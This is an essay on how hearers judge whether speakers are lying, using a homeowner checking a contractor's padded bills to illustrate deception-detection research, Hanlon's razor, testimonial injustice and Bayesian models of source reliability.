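Two theories of how hearers decide whether to believe a speaker differ on whether hearers ordinarily make that decision at all. Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, holds that people passively take others to be honest, and that the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them unless something triggers suspicion. On this account, the homeowner didn't consider whether the contractor was honest when she paid her first bill.

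Levine thinks believing people by default is good on the whole. Communication could hardly work if people stopped to question every remark, and since most people are honest most of the time, the default is usually right, though it lets an occasional lie succeed. As a graduate student, he ran an experiment that made some participants highly suspicious, and found that even they judged more messages true than false. He first put this down to lazy thinking and only later came to see it as useful.

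A hearer may become suspicious when she notices that the speaker has a motive to deceive, that he seems shifty, that his story is incoherent, or that it conflicts with facts she already knows. Someone else may also warn her. The contractor's interest in the rewiring job is a motive to deceive, and a bill for cable that isn't in the house conflicts with a known fact. A shifty manner can raise suspicion as readily as a false invoice, but it is much weaker evidence of a lie.

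The value of a warning depends partly on who gives it. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* describes an experiment in which 209 people saw a journalist accuse a politician of deception in a news interview. Whether they believed the accusation depended on whether they thought the journalist had a motive to deceive. If a rival builder tells the homeowner that the contractor is a crook, she too has to consider whether the rival has a motive to deceive her.

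Suspicion alone doesn't make people better at telling lies from truths. Levine points out that suspicious people recognise more lies but fewer truths, so their overall accuracy tends to stay about the same. Suspicion helps when it leads people to look for better evidence.

Street's adaptive lie detector account holds that hearers make an informed judgement from whatever information they have, rather than believing by default. They use a good clue to whether the particular statement is true if they have one. A speaker's behaviour seldom provides such a clue, so they fall back on what they know about the situation, and in most situations people tell the truth. On this account, the bias toward belief is an educated guess, and it should reverse where hearers expect lies. Police officers, who report expecting most of the people they question to lie, do typically lean toward disbelief.

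Levine and Street (2024) compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*. The theories predict much the same behaviour in ordinary conversation, since a hearer who never considers that the speaker might be lying and one who considers it but thinks it unlikely will both believe the speaker. But Levine would say that the homeowner hadn't thought about the contractor's honesty before she paid, while Street would say that she had estimated it from what she knew of builders and their bills.

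Both theories predict that she will doubt the contractor once she discovers the padding. For Levine, the discovery is a trigger that stops her believing by default, and for Street, it is new information about him and his invoices. But a hearer who no longer believes by default may still lean toward belief, as the suspicious participants in Levine's experiment did. Levine writes that he has never seen a bias toward disbelief in his own data. On Street's account, she could come to expect lies from the contractor and lean toward disbelief. Neither theory settles how far she should lean, since both describe what hearers do.

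### How lies come to light

People are bad at reading faces, so they must discover lies in some other way. In a 2002 study that Michaelian reports, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. Information from a third party played a part in about 52 per cent of cases, physical evidence in about 31 per cent, and the speaker's behaviour in only 11 per cent. Behaviour was enough by itself in about 2 per cent. Fewer than 15 per cent of the students had detected the lie when they heard it. Most found out considerably later, which Michaelian compares to the way a police detective works.

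Park and colleagues acknowledged that the study has serious limitations. Students could describe only lies they had discovered, and they may have misremembered how they discovered them. A lie revealed by a friend's phone call probably makes a better story than one noticed in a hesitation. The result has also not held up uniformly. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) also found that people mention behaviour less often when they recall a real discovery than when they say how lies can be detected in general. But behaviour was still the most common answer for real discoveries. FORRT's *Police Detection of Deception*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

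So the figure of 2 per cent may well be too low. People who say that a liar's behaviour gave him away may sometimes be right, but the accuracy experiments count against relying on behaviour. A hearer is more likely to remember the nervous speakers she rightly suspected than the honest people she wrongly suspected, because nobody later proved them honest.

The homeowner caught the contractor by checking his bills, not by judging his voice or his eyes, so keeping calm would not have helped him.

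Michaelian has doubts about records too. Predicting that a man will lie because he has lied before treats honesty as a fixed trait, when his circumstances may explain most of his lies. This is a fair warning against counting lies without asking what prompted them. Michaelian also cites studies in which people who had dealt with a speaker before were no better at telling whether he was lying. But being familiar with someone is different from having checked what he said. A customer who has chatted with a contractor for years without comparing a single bill with the work has little evidence of his honesty. The three-month study also suggests that Michaelian's doubt is only partly justified, since more than half of the variation in lying came from lasting differences between people.

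A record is weak in a different way, because it contains only what somebody has checked. The homeowner has found two padded bills. If she never compared the others with the work, she can't tell whether those two were his only lies or just the ones she caught.

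## Deciding whether a false statement was a lie

Comparing a bill with the work can show that the bill is wrong, but it can't show directly that the contractor knew this when he sent it. He might say that he misread his own timesheet, or that he put another customer's cable on her bill by accident. Prospect's *The philosophical reason you shouldn't call people liars* (2022) says that people can usually establish that a statement is false, but that it is harder to establish that the speaker knew it. Occasionally there is conclusive evidence, such as a document showing that the speaker knew the truth all along, but more often the accuser has only a strong hunch.

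### Evidence that a speaker knew

Without conclusive evidence of a lie, a hearer can start with what the speaker was in a position to know. A man who counts his own hours almost certainly knows how many he worked, so if he bills for twelve instead of eight, the only innocent explanations are a writing error or a lapse of memory. He could much more easily be honestly mistaken about the condition of old wiring.

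Two well-known political statements differ in a similar way. Cardiff University's blog post *Poisonous Words* (2018) discusses what Boris Johnson, then Britain's Conservative foreign secretary, said on German television after a Russian double agent was poisoned in Salisbury. He said scientists at a military laboratory had been "absolutely categorical" that the nerve agent came from Russia, but the laboratory's chief executive later said they could identify the nerve agent but not its source. The Labour prime minister Tony Blair's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was also false, but he depended on other people's reports about a distant country, whereas Johnson was reporting what scientists had told him. According to Prospect, more than one detailed inquiry has found no strong evidence that Blair knew his claim was false. *Poisonous Words* argues fairly confidently that Johnson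 lied, but it relies partly on his past record, and he could still have misunderstood the scientists.

The direction of a speaker's errors is also evidence. Suppose that an honest but careless contractor is as likely to charge too little as too much. The chance that all of n independent errors favour him is then

(1/2)ⁿ,

which is 1 in 4 for two bills and 1 in 64 for six. The homeowner's two bills therefore prove little by their direction alone. They prove even less if she checked only the bills that looked high, because she would then have found overcharges and missed undercharges even with an honest man. She should also check some that looked normal or low. A long run of errors in his favour would show that something pushes them that way, but he might just round up when unsure and never look twice at a total that pleases him.

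Repetition after correction removes some of these excuses. If the homeowner shows him the timesheet and he sends the same bill again, he can't say that he forgot the figure. Zack Davis argues in *Assume Bad Faith* that someone who is merely biased will often give way to a good enough counterargument, whereas a conscious liar will tell more lies to protect the first. However, a correction shows that a speaker knows better only if he has heard it and has reason to accept it. The Cardiff University post describes a hypothetical "Credulous Trump" who relies only on unreliable sources and believes his own ridiculous claims. He could repeat a falsehood after any number of newspapers had corrected it, because he wouldn't believe them.

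Telling different stories to different audiences is stronger evidence, and a hearer can use it without knowing the truth. If the contractor tells the homeowner on Monday that the wiring must come out, and tells her insurer on Tuesday that it is sound, he disbelieved at least one of those statements unless he learned something in between. A mismatch between words and conduct is weaker evidence. In 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, accused some government and business leaders of saying one thing about climate change while doing another, and said they were lying. Prospect endorses his use of the word. Some may well have been lying, but people also sincerely make promises that they fail to keep.

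Several of these signs together suggest that the contractor lied. He knew his hours, he gained both times, and a misread timesheet can't explain the cable. If he was honest, he made two unrelated mistakes, both in his favour. That is possible, but the homeowner can reasonably call the bills lies.

### Hanlon's razor

A more forgiving customer might quote the proverb "Never attribute to malice that which can be adequately explained by stupidity." The entry *Hanlon's Razor* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hackers' slang, mentions a claim that Robert J. Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania, coined it, and notes a very similar remark in Robert Heinlein's story *Logic of Empire*.

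In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) restate the rule more carefully. They hold that when a moral defect and an epistemic one are both plausible explanations for an error, people should not blame the moral defect if the epistemic one explains the error adequately. They use both terms broadly, so that "malice" includes self-interest and prejudice as well as ill will, and "stupidity" includes bad information and lapses of attention. On this reading, a contractor who pads a bill for money acts with malice even if he wishes his customer well.

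The razor might be good advice because it corrects a bias towards assuming bad motives. Ballantyne and Ditto review studies in which people expected others to act on the worst motive available to them, and in which people attributed self-interest to their political and moral opponents, especially when they were heavily involved in the issue. But the razor could overcorrect. It would make judgements more accurate in general only if stupidity caused more errors than malice, and Ballantyne and Ditto doubt that this holds across the range of disputes. Sometimes the other side is right, so there is no error to explain. Other errors involve both stupidity and malice, such as Richard Nixon's order to break into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist.

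The razor is needed only for false statements, so its accuracy depends on the proportion of those that are lies. That proportion can be high even if most people seldom lie. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 statements are lies, and that all of these are false. If another 200 statements are honest mistakes, about a quarter of the false statements are lies. If only 30 are honest mistakes, 70 per cent are lies. The razor is therefore a sound rule where mistakes are easy and lies bring little gain, as with half-remembered dates or complicated forms, but a poor one for a contractor's statement of his own hours.

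Ballantyne and Ditto also consider whether the razor is good advice because it makes people kinder, even when it makes them less accurate, but they are uncertain. Someone who sees an opponent as a fool may be no kinder to him, and may blame him for being foolish, as people did during the Covid-19 pandemic with those who denied that masks worked. A charitable listener is also easier to exploit, because a deceiver who knows that people forgive incompetence more readily than malice can pretend to be incompetent.

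Hanlon's razor protects repeat offenders mainly when people apply it to one error at a time. Carelessness adequately explains any single wrong total, so a homeowner who considers each bill separately will never suspect the contractor. But carelessness doesn't adequately explain six errors that all favour him, so the razor doesn't protect him once the homeowner considers the bills together. If the contractor says he is hopeless with figures, the homeowner can take him at his word and stop relying on his figures.

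### The dispute over good faith

In *Assuming Positive Intent*, Nate Soares calls the ability to expect good intentions by default a public good, which people damage when they criticize one another's motives. He accepts that the damage is sometimes worth it to stop a malicious person. He limits his claim to small, high-trust communities, where he believes almost everyone is almost always trying to do good as they see it.

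Davis argues in *Assume Bad Faith* that hidden motives are ordinary, not confined to a few villains in a mostly honest world. If two friends remember different dates for a concert and one has just checked the website, the other gives way at once. Disagreements that people care about last much longer, so Davis infers that something besides the wish to be right keeps them going. He imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist arguing before a regulator about whether a gas makes birds sad. They really disagree about whether the factory may expand onto a wetland, and they argue about the gas only because the regulator has a duty to protect birds.

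If everyone has ulterior motives, finding someone's is no reason to exclude them from the conversation. Davis recommends judging arguments on their merits and not discussing intentions, except as a last resort against someone who stonewalls. Anyone who does raise motives should name a particular one, because a general accusation of bad faith gives the accused nothing specific to answer.

One commenter on the essay replied that many disagreements persist because people start from different prior beliefs. This seems right, and it makes a long dispute weaker evidence of a hidden motive. Davis's advice also suits arguments better than testimony. The homeowner can assess the contractor's reasoning about cracked insulation without considering his motives, but can't assess his report that the insulation is cracked without considering them. The friend in Davis's own example believes the report about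 the concert partly because nobody has a reason to lie about it.

Benjamin Hoffman defends talk of bad intent, but he thinks the intent is visible in conduct. His essay *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017), a reply to Soares, describes a company that tests advertisements and keeps whichever version attracts the most customers, without asking why it works. Nothing in this procedure favours true claims over false ones, so it will tend to produce false ones even if nobody at the company ever decides to mislead anyone. Hoffman says that an outsider can observe and report this pattern without knowing the company's private thoughts. When he criticised charities in this way, people often replied that the charities had never held a secret meeting and resolved to lie, which he thought beside the point.

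Hoffman also reverses the burden of proof. He treats the statement that someone honestly intends to inform as a positive claim that needs support. A community that defends itself only when the evidence is unambiguous should expect more manipulation. A commenter pointed out that accusing rivals of bad faith is also a common tactic, since such accusations can persuade even on thin evidence. The commenter asked whether the essay met the standard of evidence it set for others. The reply conceded that it did not.

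The Cardiff University post takes nearly the opposite view, that calling someone a liar is always implicitly arrogant, even when the accusation is correct, because the accuser claims to know another person's mind and rules out a genuine mistake. If outsiders could never know what a speaker believed, this argument would forbid every such accusation. But the same post concludes with fair confidence that Johnson lied, using evidence available to any outsider. This inconsistency undermines the claim about arrogance, at least where the evidence is good, but not the practical advice to be cautious.

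Prospect gives better reasons for caution. If critics accuse a politician of lying and can't prove it, he may escape a lesser charge they could have proved. According to Prospect, this happened with Blair, whose opponents could have attacked him for acting on insufficient evidence. Frequent accusations also encourage people to treat every opponent as wicked, and they weaken the word "lie". When the Criminal Bar Association, which represents barristers in England and Wales, accused the Conservative minister Dominic Raab of lying in 2022, the accusation was barely news.

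The Cardiff University post proposes a lesser charge than lying, one that needs no proof of intent. It calls a speaker epistemically negligent if he has a duty to take care over his facts, investigates less than that duty requires, and doesn't hedge enough. Its example is a tweet Donald Trump sent as a presidential candidate, saying that "of course" there was large-scale voter fraud. Whatever he believed, he owed voters some care, and even a little research would have shown that the claim was very unlikely to be true.

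This charge covers much of what Hoffman wants to report without using the phrase "bad intent", which most people will take to mean a conscious plan, however he defines it. The homeowner would do better to tell her neighbours that two of the contractor's bills were too high and that he billed her for cable he never bought. She can defend both of those claims and leave her neighbours to draw their own conclusion.

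### Suspecting the wrong people

Some speakers come under suspicion without having said anything false. Miranda Fricker (2007), not to be confused with Elizabeth Fricker, who argued against the presumptive right to trust, examines how this affects them in *Testimonial Injustice*. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer gives her less credibility than the evidence supports. Some deficits are innocent errors that do the speaker no injustice. Miranda Fricker imagines an ethicist who discounts a man's views on ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, although he is an ethicist employed by a medical department. A deficit becomes testimonial injustice when prejudice causes it.

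Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Tom Robinson, a black man, is accused of raping a white woman. The evidence shows that her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. His lawyer asks the white jurors to give up "the evil assumption" that all black people lie, but they convict him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe Robinson is guilty. They withdraw charity about his sincerity because of his race, though nothing he has ever said gives them grounds to.

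She calls such an injustice systematic when the same prejudice affects a person across work, education, law and other parts of life. An incidental injustice is confined to a single setting, as when a journal's referees dogmatically dislike one research method, but it can still ruin a career.

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) that giving people too much credibility can also wrong them. Fricker mostly denies this, arguing that credibility is not generally scarce. But it can be scarce in a trial. Fricker herself describes the jury's choice between Robinson and his accuser as zero-sum, so any undeserved belief in one counts against the other.

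Honest people can also draw suspicion for reasons other than prejudice against a group. For *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (2021), Lim, Young and Brewer filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic people truthfully denying that they had taken $20 from an envelope. Each of 713 viewers watched one video and rated how deceptive the person seemed, on a scale from 2 to 12. The autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher on average. When the researchers asked viewers to suppose that the speaker was autistic and judge again, the gap shrank to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant, though viewers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The researchers had expected averted eyes and fidgeting to explain the difference, but neither did. An earlier study found autistic witnesses as credible as other people, but those witnesses were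 describing an event and had no apparent reason to lie. Autistic people may therefore be at a disadvantage mainly when they are already under suspicion, which is when seeming deceptive does them the most harm.

An accurate generalisation can mislead a hearer too. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, reports three cases in which Fricker thinks a disbelieving hearer does no wrong: a sincere speaker who is so shy that he looks shifty, an honest used-car salesman, and a habitual liar who truthfully shouts that the house is on fire. Maitra replies that whether the hearer does wrong depends on what is at stake and what else the hearer could have done. A police officer who dismisses a rape victim because she seems shifty, without checking further, wrongs her even if shiftiness were a reliable sign of lying. By the same reasoning, the habitual liar's neighbours may fairly doubt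 him, but they should still look for smoke, since that takes only a moment.

A reputation for lying may rest on evidence no better than the jurors had. If five neighbours tell the homeowner that an electrician is a crook, she should ask what each of them checked, because they may all be repeating one story that began with somebody who disliked his accent. Maitra adds that people can be prejudiced through what they fail to look for. She describes a man who thinks black people are lazy on the evidence of a few neighbours. He would change his mind if he met others nearby, but he avoids them out of dislike. Selective checking can distort a record in a similar way. A customer who audits only the tradesmen she already distrusts will find most of her false bills among them, even if the others make just as many errors.

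Ballantyne and Ditto cite psychologists who suggest that suspicious people may turn cold and guarded, which makes the people they suspect act strangely and look guiltier. The homeowner can check her suspicion by asking whether she would have called the same wrong bill a mistake if it had come from a tradesman she liked.

### Acting without a verdict

If she calls an honest man a liar, she wrongs him, may cost him work, and loses whatever he could have told her. If she excuses a liar, he may overcharge her again and go on to cheat her neighbours. How sure she needs to be depends on how these harms compare. Let p be the probability that the contractor lied, F the harm of accusing him if he is honest, and M the harm of staying silent if he is not. Accusing him does less harm on average when

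p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a missed lie, she should be more than 90 per cent sure before she makes it. She can be much less sure and still have good reason to check his next bill. If the check costs her a twentieth of what it would save when the bill is padded, it is worth doing whenever the chance of padding exceeds 5 per cent. She can therefore check the bill of a man she thinks is probably honest, without accusing him of anything.

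For many purposes, the homeowner needn't decide whether the contractor lied. Davis gives the example of someone who calls a green apple red because he is either lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. In both cases his report doesn't depend on the apple's colour, so a hearer learns nothing about the colour from it. If the contractor's bills are regularly too high, the homeowner has reason to stop relying on them, whether the cause is greed or bad arithmetic.

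His intent still matters when she tries to predict what he will do next. A careless man should undercharge as well as overcharge, and he will probably keep doing both after she announces that she will check every bill. A liar has reason to stop padding the hours once he knows she is counting them, and to cheat instead on something she can't see, such as the grade of cable behind the plaster. If the overcharges stop as soon as she starts checking, that is some evidence that they were deliberate.

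## Calculating how much a record of lying should count

The homeowner has good reason to think the contractor lied about his bills, but she still has to decide how far his warning should change her opinion of the wiring. She can use probability theory to work this out. The figures below are only illustrations, and any figures of her own would be guesses, but the calculation shows which guesses matter. It starts when he gives the warning, before any electrician has looked at the wiring.

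### What the warning is worth

Bayes' rule states how a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is simplest when written in odds. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because there is one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

When the evidence is a person's statement, the likelihood ratio is the probability that they would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

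Suppose one in ten houses like hers has dangerous wiring, so she starts with a 10 per cent probability of danger. An honest contractor might miss a fault or mistake a stain for a scorch mark, so he would warn her with probability 0.9 if the wiring is dangerous and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. An honest contractor's warning therefore raises the probability of danger to 67 per cent.

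A dishonest contractor who wants the job would warn her with probability 0.95 if the wiring is dangerous and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.2, so his warning raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 12. The warning is nearly worthless, but it isn't evidence that the wiring is safe.

The guess that matters most here is the 0.8. If he would raise a false alarm over sound wiring only 40 per cent of the time, the same warning would raise her estimate of the chance of a fault to 21 per cent. Raising the 0.95 makes hardly any difference, since the ratio would be only 1.25 even if he never missed a real fault.

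He might instead tell her the wiring is fine and give up a job he could have had. The dishonest contractor would say this with probability 0.05 if the wiring is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not. The ratio is a quarter, so the probability of danger falls to about 3 per cent. She learns more from this than from his warning, because he had less to gain by making it up.

She may also be unsure whether he is a cheat or merely careless. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she can average their probabilities of warning her, which gives 0.925 if the wiring is dangerous and 0.425 if it is not. The table gives the probability of danger in each case.

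| | Honest contractor | Dishonest contractor | Even odds on his honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| He warns of danger | 67% | 12% | 19% |
| He says the wiring is fine | 1% | 3% | 1% |

If she thinks the contractor is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, she should put the probability that his warning is true at 19 per cent, much nearer to the figure for a dishonest man than to the figure for an honest one. In houses like hers, a dishonest contractor would give a warning 81.5 per cent of the time and an honest one 13.5 per cent of the time, so the warning should also raise her estimate of the probability that he is dishonest from 50 to 86 per cent.

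She must use the 86 per cent only for the next thing he tells her, not to judge the same warning again. If she did reuse it on the warning, she would get 13 per cent instead of 19, because she would be counting the warning's improbability twice, which is the mistake Fricker warned against.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show why possible deception weakens rare messages more than common ones. In their example, a relative asks for money with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 when not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both requests have a likelihood ratio of 2. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the sender is a scammer who always asks, the relative's ratio stays at about 1.97, while the acquaintance's drops to 1.01. Genuine requests from acquaintances are so rare that scammers would send nearly all the requests that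 arrive.

### When a liar's word supports the opposite

A statement is evidence against itself only when the speaker is more likely to make it if it is false than if it is true. The contractor's warning would be evidence that the wiring is sound only if he warned customers with sound wiring more readily than customers with dangerous wiring. He has no reason to do that, since a real fault would get him the job just as well as an invented one. Most liars say whatever serves them, whether it is true or false.

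To be reliably wrong, a source must have a reason to lie whatever the facts are. Suppose that the only likely danger is a cable the contractor drilled through last month. If he did damage it, he wants to hide the damage, so he says the wiring is fine with probability 0.9. If he did not, he wants the rewiring job, so he says the wiring is fine with probability only 0.2. His reassurance now has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of danger, and should raise the probability of danger from 10 to 33 per cent. Such cases exist, but the homeowner would need to know about the drilling to recognise this one.

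A consistent liar also has to know the truth to avoid it, and his customers must not notice the pattern. If they did, they could reverse what he said, and he would be as useful to them as an honest man. But Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanisms of mistrust* that a lie reveals the right answer only when there are two possible answers. If a contractor falsely says that a fault is in the kitchen circuit of a house with eight circuits, the homeowner still has seven to test.

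### Two models of an unreliable source

Philosophers have built these two kinds of unreliability into competing probabilistic models. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either fully reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomiser, which makes a positive report with a fixed probability, a, whatever the facts are. They wrote about scientific instruments, but the model applies to speakers too.

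Let h be the hearer's probability for a claim before she hears it, and r her probability that the source is reliable. The source can make the claim in two ways: it is reliable and the claim is true, with probability hr, or it is a randomiser and happened to say so, with probability (1 − r)a. After hearing the claim,

probability that the claim is true = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a),

probability that the source is reliable = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

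If h is 0.1 and r and a are both 0.5, a warning raises the probability of danger from 10 to 25 per cent and lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 50 to 17 per cent. If the randomiser gives warnings 80 per cent of the time (a = 0.8), the probability of danger rises to only 20 per cent and the probability of reliability falls to 11 per cent. These figures are close to those for the contractor with even odds on his honesty.

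The formulas imply that a claim never becomes less probable because a source made it, however unreliable the source is. They also imply that trust in the source rises only if h is greater than a, meaning that the claim's probability beforehand was higher than the probability that a randomiser would make it.

Bovens and Hartmann also derive the stranger result that a second report agreeing with the first can make a claim less likely. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her house was badly built. Each room has a 30 per cent chance of a fault if the house was badly built and a 10 per cent chance if it was not. She thinks the contractor is as likely to be reliable as not, and that if he is unreliable, he will report a fault in 90 per cent of rooms whatever their condition. When he reports a fault in the kitchen, her probability that the house was badly built rises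 to 55 per cent. When he reports another in the bathroom, it falls to 52 per cent, because she is now almost sure that he reports faults everywhere.

Modelling a liar as a randomiser gives too much weight to consistent answers. A randomiser that is asked the same question several times will sooner or later contradict itself, so in this model consistency is a sign of reliability. But a liar can repeat the same lie. The contractor who says on five separate days that the same cable is dangerous has given the homeowner little more evidence than he gave her on the first day.

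Erik Olsson's model, which Olsson (2013) describes in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, allows for systematic falsehood. A source can have any reliability from 0, for one that is always wrong, to 1, for one that is always right. The hearer spreads her belief over this whole range and revises it after each report. If M is the average of that spread, the likelihood ratio of the next report is

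M / (1 − M).

When M is 0.5, she ignores the source. When M is below 0.5, she takes its statements as evidence for the opposite. At 0.2, for example, a warning would lower her estimate of the probability of danger from 10 to about 3 per cent.

Olsson's model is therefore more general, but Bovens and Hartmann's is the safer default for most liars. A hearer who can treat a source's claims as evidence for the opposite may do so when the source is merely uninformative, or even right. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn point out in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020) that if few people lie systematically, a hearer who rules out systematic lying may end up with more accurate beliefs.

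They also tested whether the extra possibility helps against a systematic liar. Their simulated hearers started undecided about a claim, with an average trust of two-thirds in the source, and received ten reports. Hearers using Olsson's model failed to detect a consistent liar, and so did those using Bovens and Hartmann's. A mildly trusting hearer partly believes the first lie. The next lie agrees with that belief, so her trust grows. Hearers who never revised their trust did about as well. Hearers using Olsson's model did better when told in advance how often claims of that kind were true, but they still made large errors in many conditions.

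### Estimating reliability from checked statements

These hearers could compare the reports only with their own beliefs. Merdes and colleagues distinguish this from learning by outcomes, where the hearer finds out what was true and scores the source accordingly. The homeowner learned by outcomes when she compared the bills with the work.

The experiments by Schulz and colleagues suggest that people deal with an unreliable source much better when they learn the right answers. Participants judged which of two policies, green or blue, was better for an imaginary planet, using endorsements from five experts at a news station. At one station, each expert backed the better policy only a quarter of the time. In one experiment, 123 people learned the right answer after every round, and by the end of 28 rounds they were choosing the opposite of what this station advised and doing almost as well as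 with a helpful one. Another 111 people could check the station only against a second panel, which was sometimes wrong. At first they believed the station and did worse than chance, and later they mostly ignored it.

People had more trouble with a slanted station, whose experts each backed blue 90 per cent of the time when blue was better and 50 per cent of the time when it was not. Even when shown the right answers, many participants failed to notice the slant, and when feedback was unclear, the group as a whole showed no sign of noticing it. The dishonest contractor resembles this station because he warns of a fault whether or not there is one, only slightly more often when there is. He may therefore be harder to detect than a man who always lies.

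A simple way to turn checks into an estimate of how often a source is right is

(true + 1) / (checked + 2),

where "true" is the number of checked statements that proved true. This amounts to starting with one imaginary true statement and one imaginary false one, so that a few checks cannot produce certainty. With no checks the estimate is one half. Two false bills out of two give one quarter, not zero, and 98 true statements out of 100 give 97 per cent. A hearer who starts with more trust can add more imaginary truths. Starting with two truths and one falsehood, the homeowner would put the contractor at 40 per cent after two false bills. The choice matters much less once she has checked fifty.

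The formula assumes that the checked statements are a fair sample. Suppose the contractor padded four of his 20 bills. The homeowner checks only the five that look suspicious, which include all four padded ones. Her estimate is 2/7, or 29 per cent, although 80 per cent of his bills were correct. If she had checked all 20, her estimate would have been 77 per cent. The lower figure is a fair guide to his next suspicious-looking bill, but not to his bills in general. Picking bills at random would avoid the bias.

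A high score can also mislead her. If nine houses in ten have sound wiring, a contractor who tells every customer that the wiring is fine will be right 90 per cent of the time, but his assurance gives no information about any particular house. To get a likelihood ratio, she needs separate counts for sound and dangerous houses. Suppose she learns from some of her contractor's former customers that he gave warnings in 14 of 18 houses with sound wiring and in all three with dangerous wiring. The formula puts the chance of a warning at 75 per cent for sound wiring and 80 per cent for dangerous wiring, a ratio of just under 1.1.

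She will rarely have figures like these about wiring, but she can use his bills to estimate how likely he is to be honest. Suppose that one contractor in ten is dishonest, that dishonest contractors pad half their bills, and that honest ones overcharge by mistake on 5 per cent. Each overcharge multiplies the odds of dishonesty by ten. One overcharge raises the probability that he is dishonest from 10 to 53 per cent, and two raise it to 92. If she applies that last figure to his warning about the wiring, the warning leaves the probability of danger at about 12 per cent, close to what it would be if she were certain that he was a cheat. Whether a record of padding bills does carry over to warnings about wiring is a separate question.

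Correct bills count in his favour, but each counts for less than an overcharge. On the same figures, each correct bill multiplies the odds that he is honest by 1.9, so it takes four to outweigh one overcharge. The difference arises because honest and dishonest contractors both often bill correctly but only dishonest ones often overcharge, not because the calculation is especially harsh on liars.

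### How surprising claims lower trust

People never check most of what they hear, but they can still judge a speaker by how plausible the claims sound. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do.

In two experiments, people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning what he had said. Michael, for example, was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and he recommended either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the speaker's rating by about half a point in both experiments. Surprising claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the experiment with 131 people, recruited largely through a Swedish university. In a repeat with 79 online workers, they lowered it by only 0.2 points, too little to tell whether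 there was any effect.

In a further experiment, 416 people read that Michael had told somebody about the cough remedy, and that he later said a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Reliability was never mentioned and nobody asked them to judge Michael, but they still found the later claim more convincing, by about 0.6 points out of 10, if the earlier one had been expected.

The participants had no proof that the surprising claims were false. Separate groups of people rated such claims 3.0 and 4.3 out of 10 on average, which is doubtful but far from impossible. Participants marked a speaker down for claims they only expected to be wrong, so Collins and colleagues distinguish this effect from keeping a track record.

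Collins and colleagues also asked how convincing people found a claim before and after they learned who had made it. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by about two points, while unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in its repeat. This fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a useless source has no effect. But participants first saw the claim without a speaker, and may have given it some credit just because somebody had stated it. When they learned that the speaker was a drug addict, they may have withdrawn that credit without treating his word as evidence for the opposite.

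### Distrust that seals itself

A hearer can reasonably trust a speaker somewhat less after an implausible claim. The homeowner did this when she concluded from the warning that the contractor was probably dishonest. But how plausible a claim seems depends on what the hearer already believes, which may be wrong.

Suppose two neighbours each think a builder is 50 per cent likely to be reliable in Bovens and Hartmann's sense, with a at 0.5. One thinks it 10 per cent likely that her wiring is dangerous. The other has smelled burning and thinks it 90 per cent likely. The builder tells both that their wiring is dangerous. The first neighbour's probability that he is reliable falls to 17 per cent, and the second's rises to 64 per cent. If the wiring in both houses is dangerous, the first neighbour, who needed the warning more, now trusts him less even though he was right.

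In Olsson's model, a hearer who checks none of a speaker's claims can even come to treat what he says as evidence for the opposite. Suppose her average trust in him is two-thirds, as in the simulations by Merdes and colleagues, and he makes three unrelated claims, each of which she thinks 10 per cent likely. After the first, she raises that claim's probability to 18 per cent but lowers her average trust to 55 per cent. The second claim therefore rises only to 12 per cent, and her trust drops to 45 per cent. Because her trust is now below one half, she treats his third assertion as evidence against the claim and lowers its probability to 8 per cent. This would happen even if all three claims were true and he was trying to correct her mistakes.

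The speaker can't easily reverse this, because more corrections make him look worse and he can regain her trust only by telling her what she already thinks. Collins and colleagues expect the same process to help divide political opponents, such as Republicans and Democrats in the United States, if each side trusts the other less when it says unexpected things and then treats the other's statements as evidence that the opposite is true.

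People who start out agreeing about a claim can also come to disagree. Henderson and Gebharter argue in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that a difference in how much they trust the source is enough. If two people both give a claim a 10 per cent probability, but one has an average trust in the speaker of two-thirds and the other of two-fifths, then by Olsson's formula the same testimony raises the first person's probability to 18 per cent and lowers the second's to 7 per cent. Olsson found in simulations that whole groups of ideally rational inquirers could polarise under various plausible conditions, as *Why Bayesian agents polarize* recounts.

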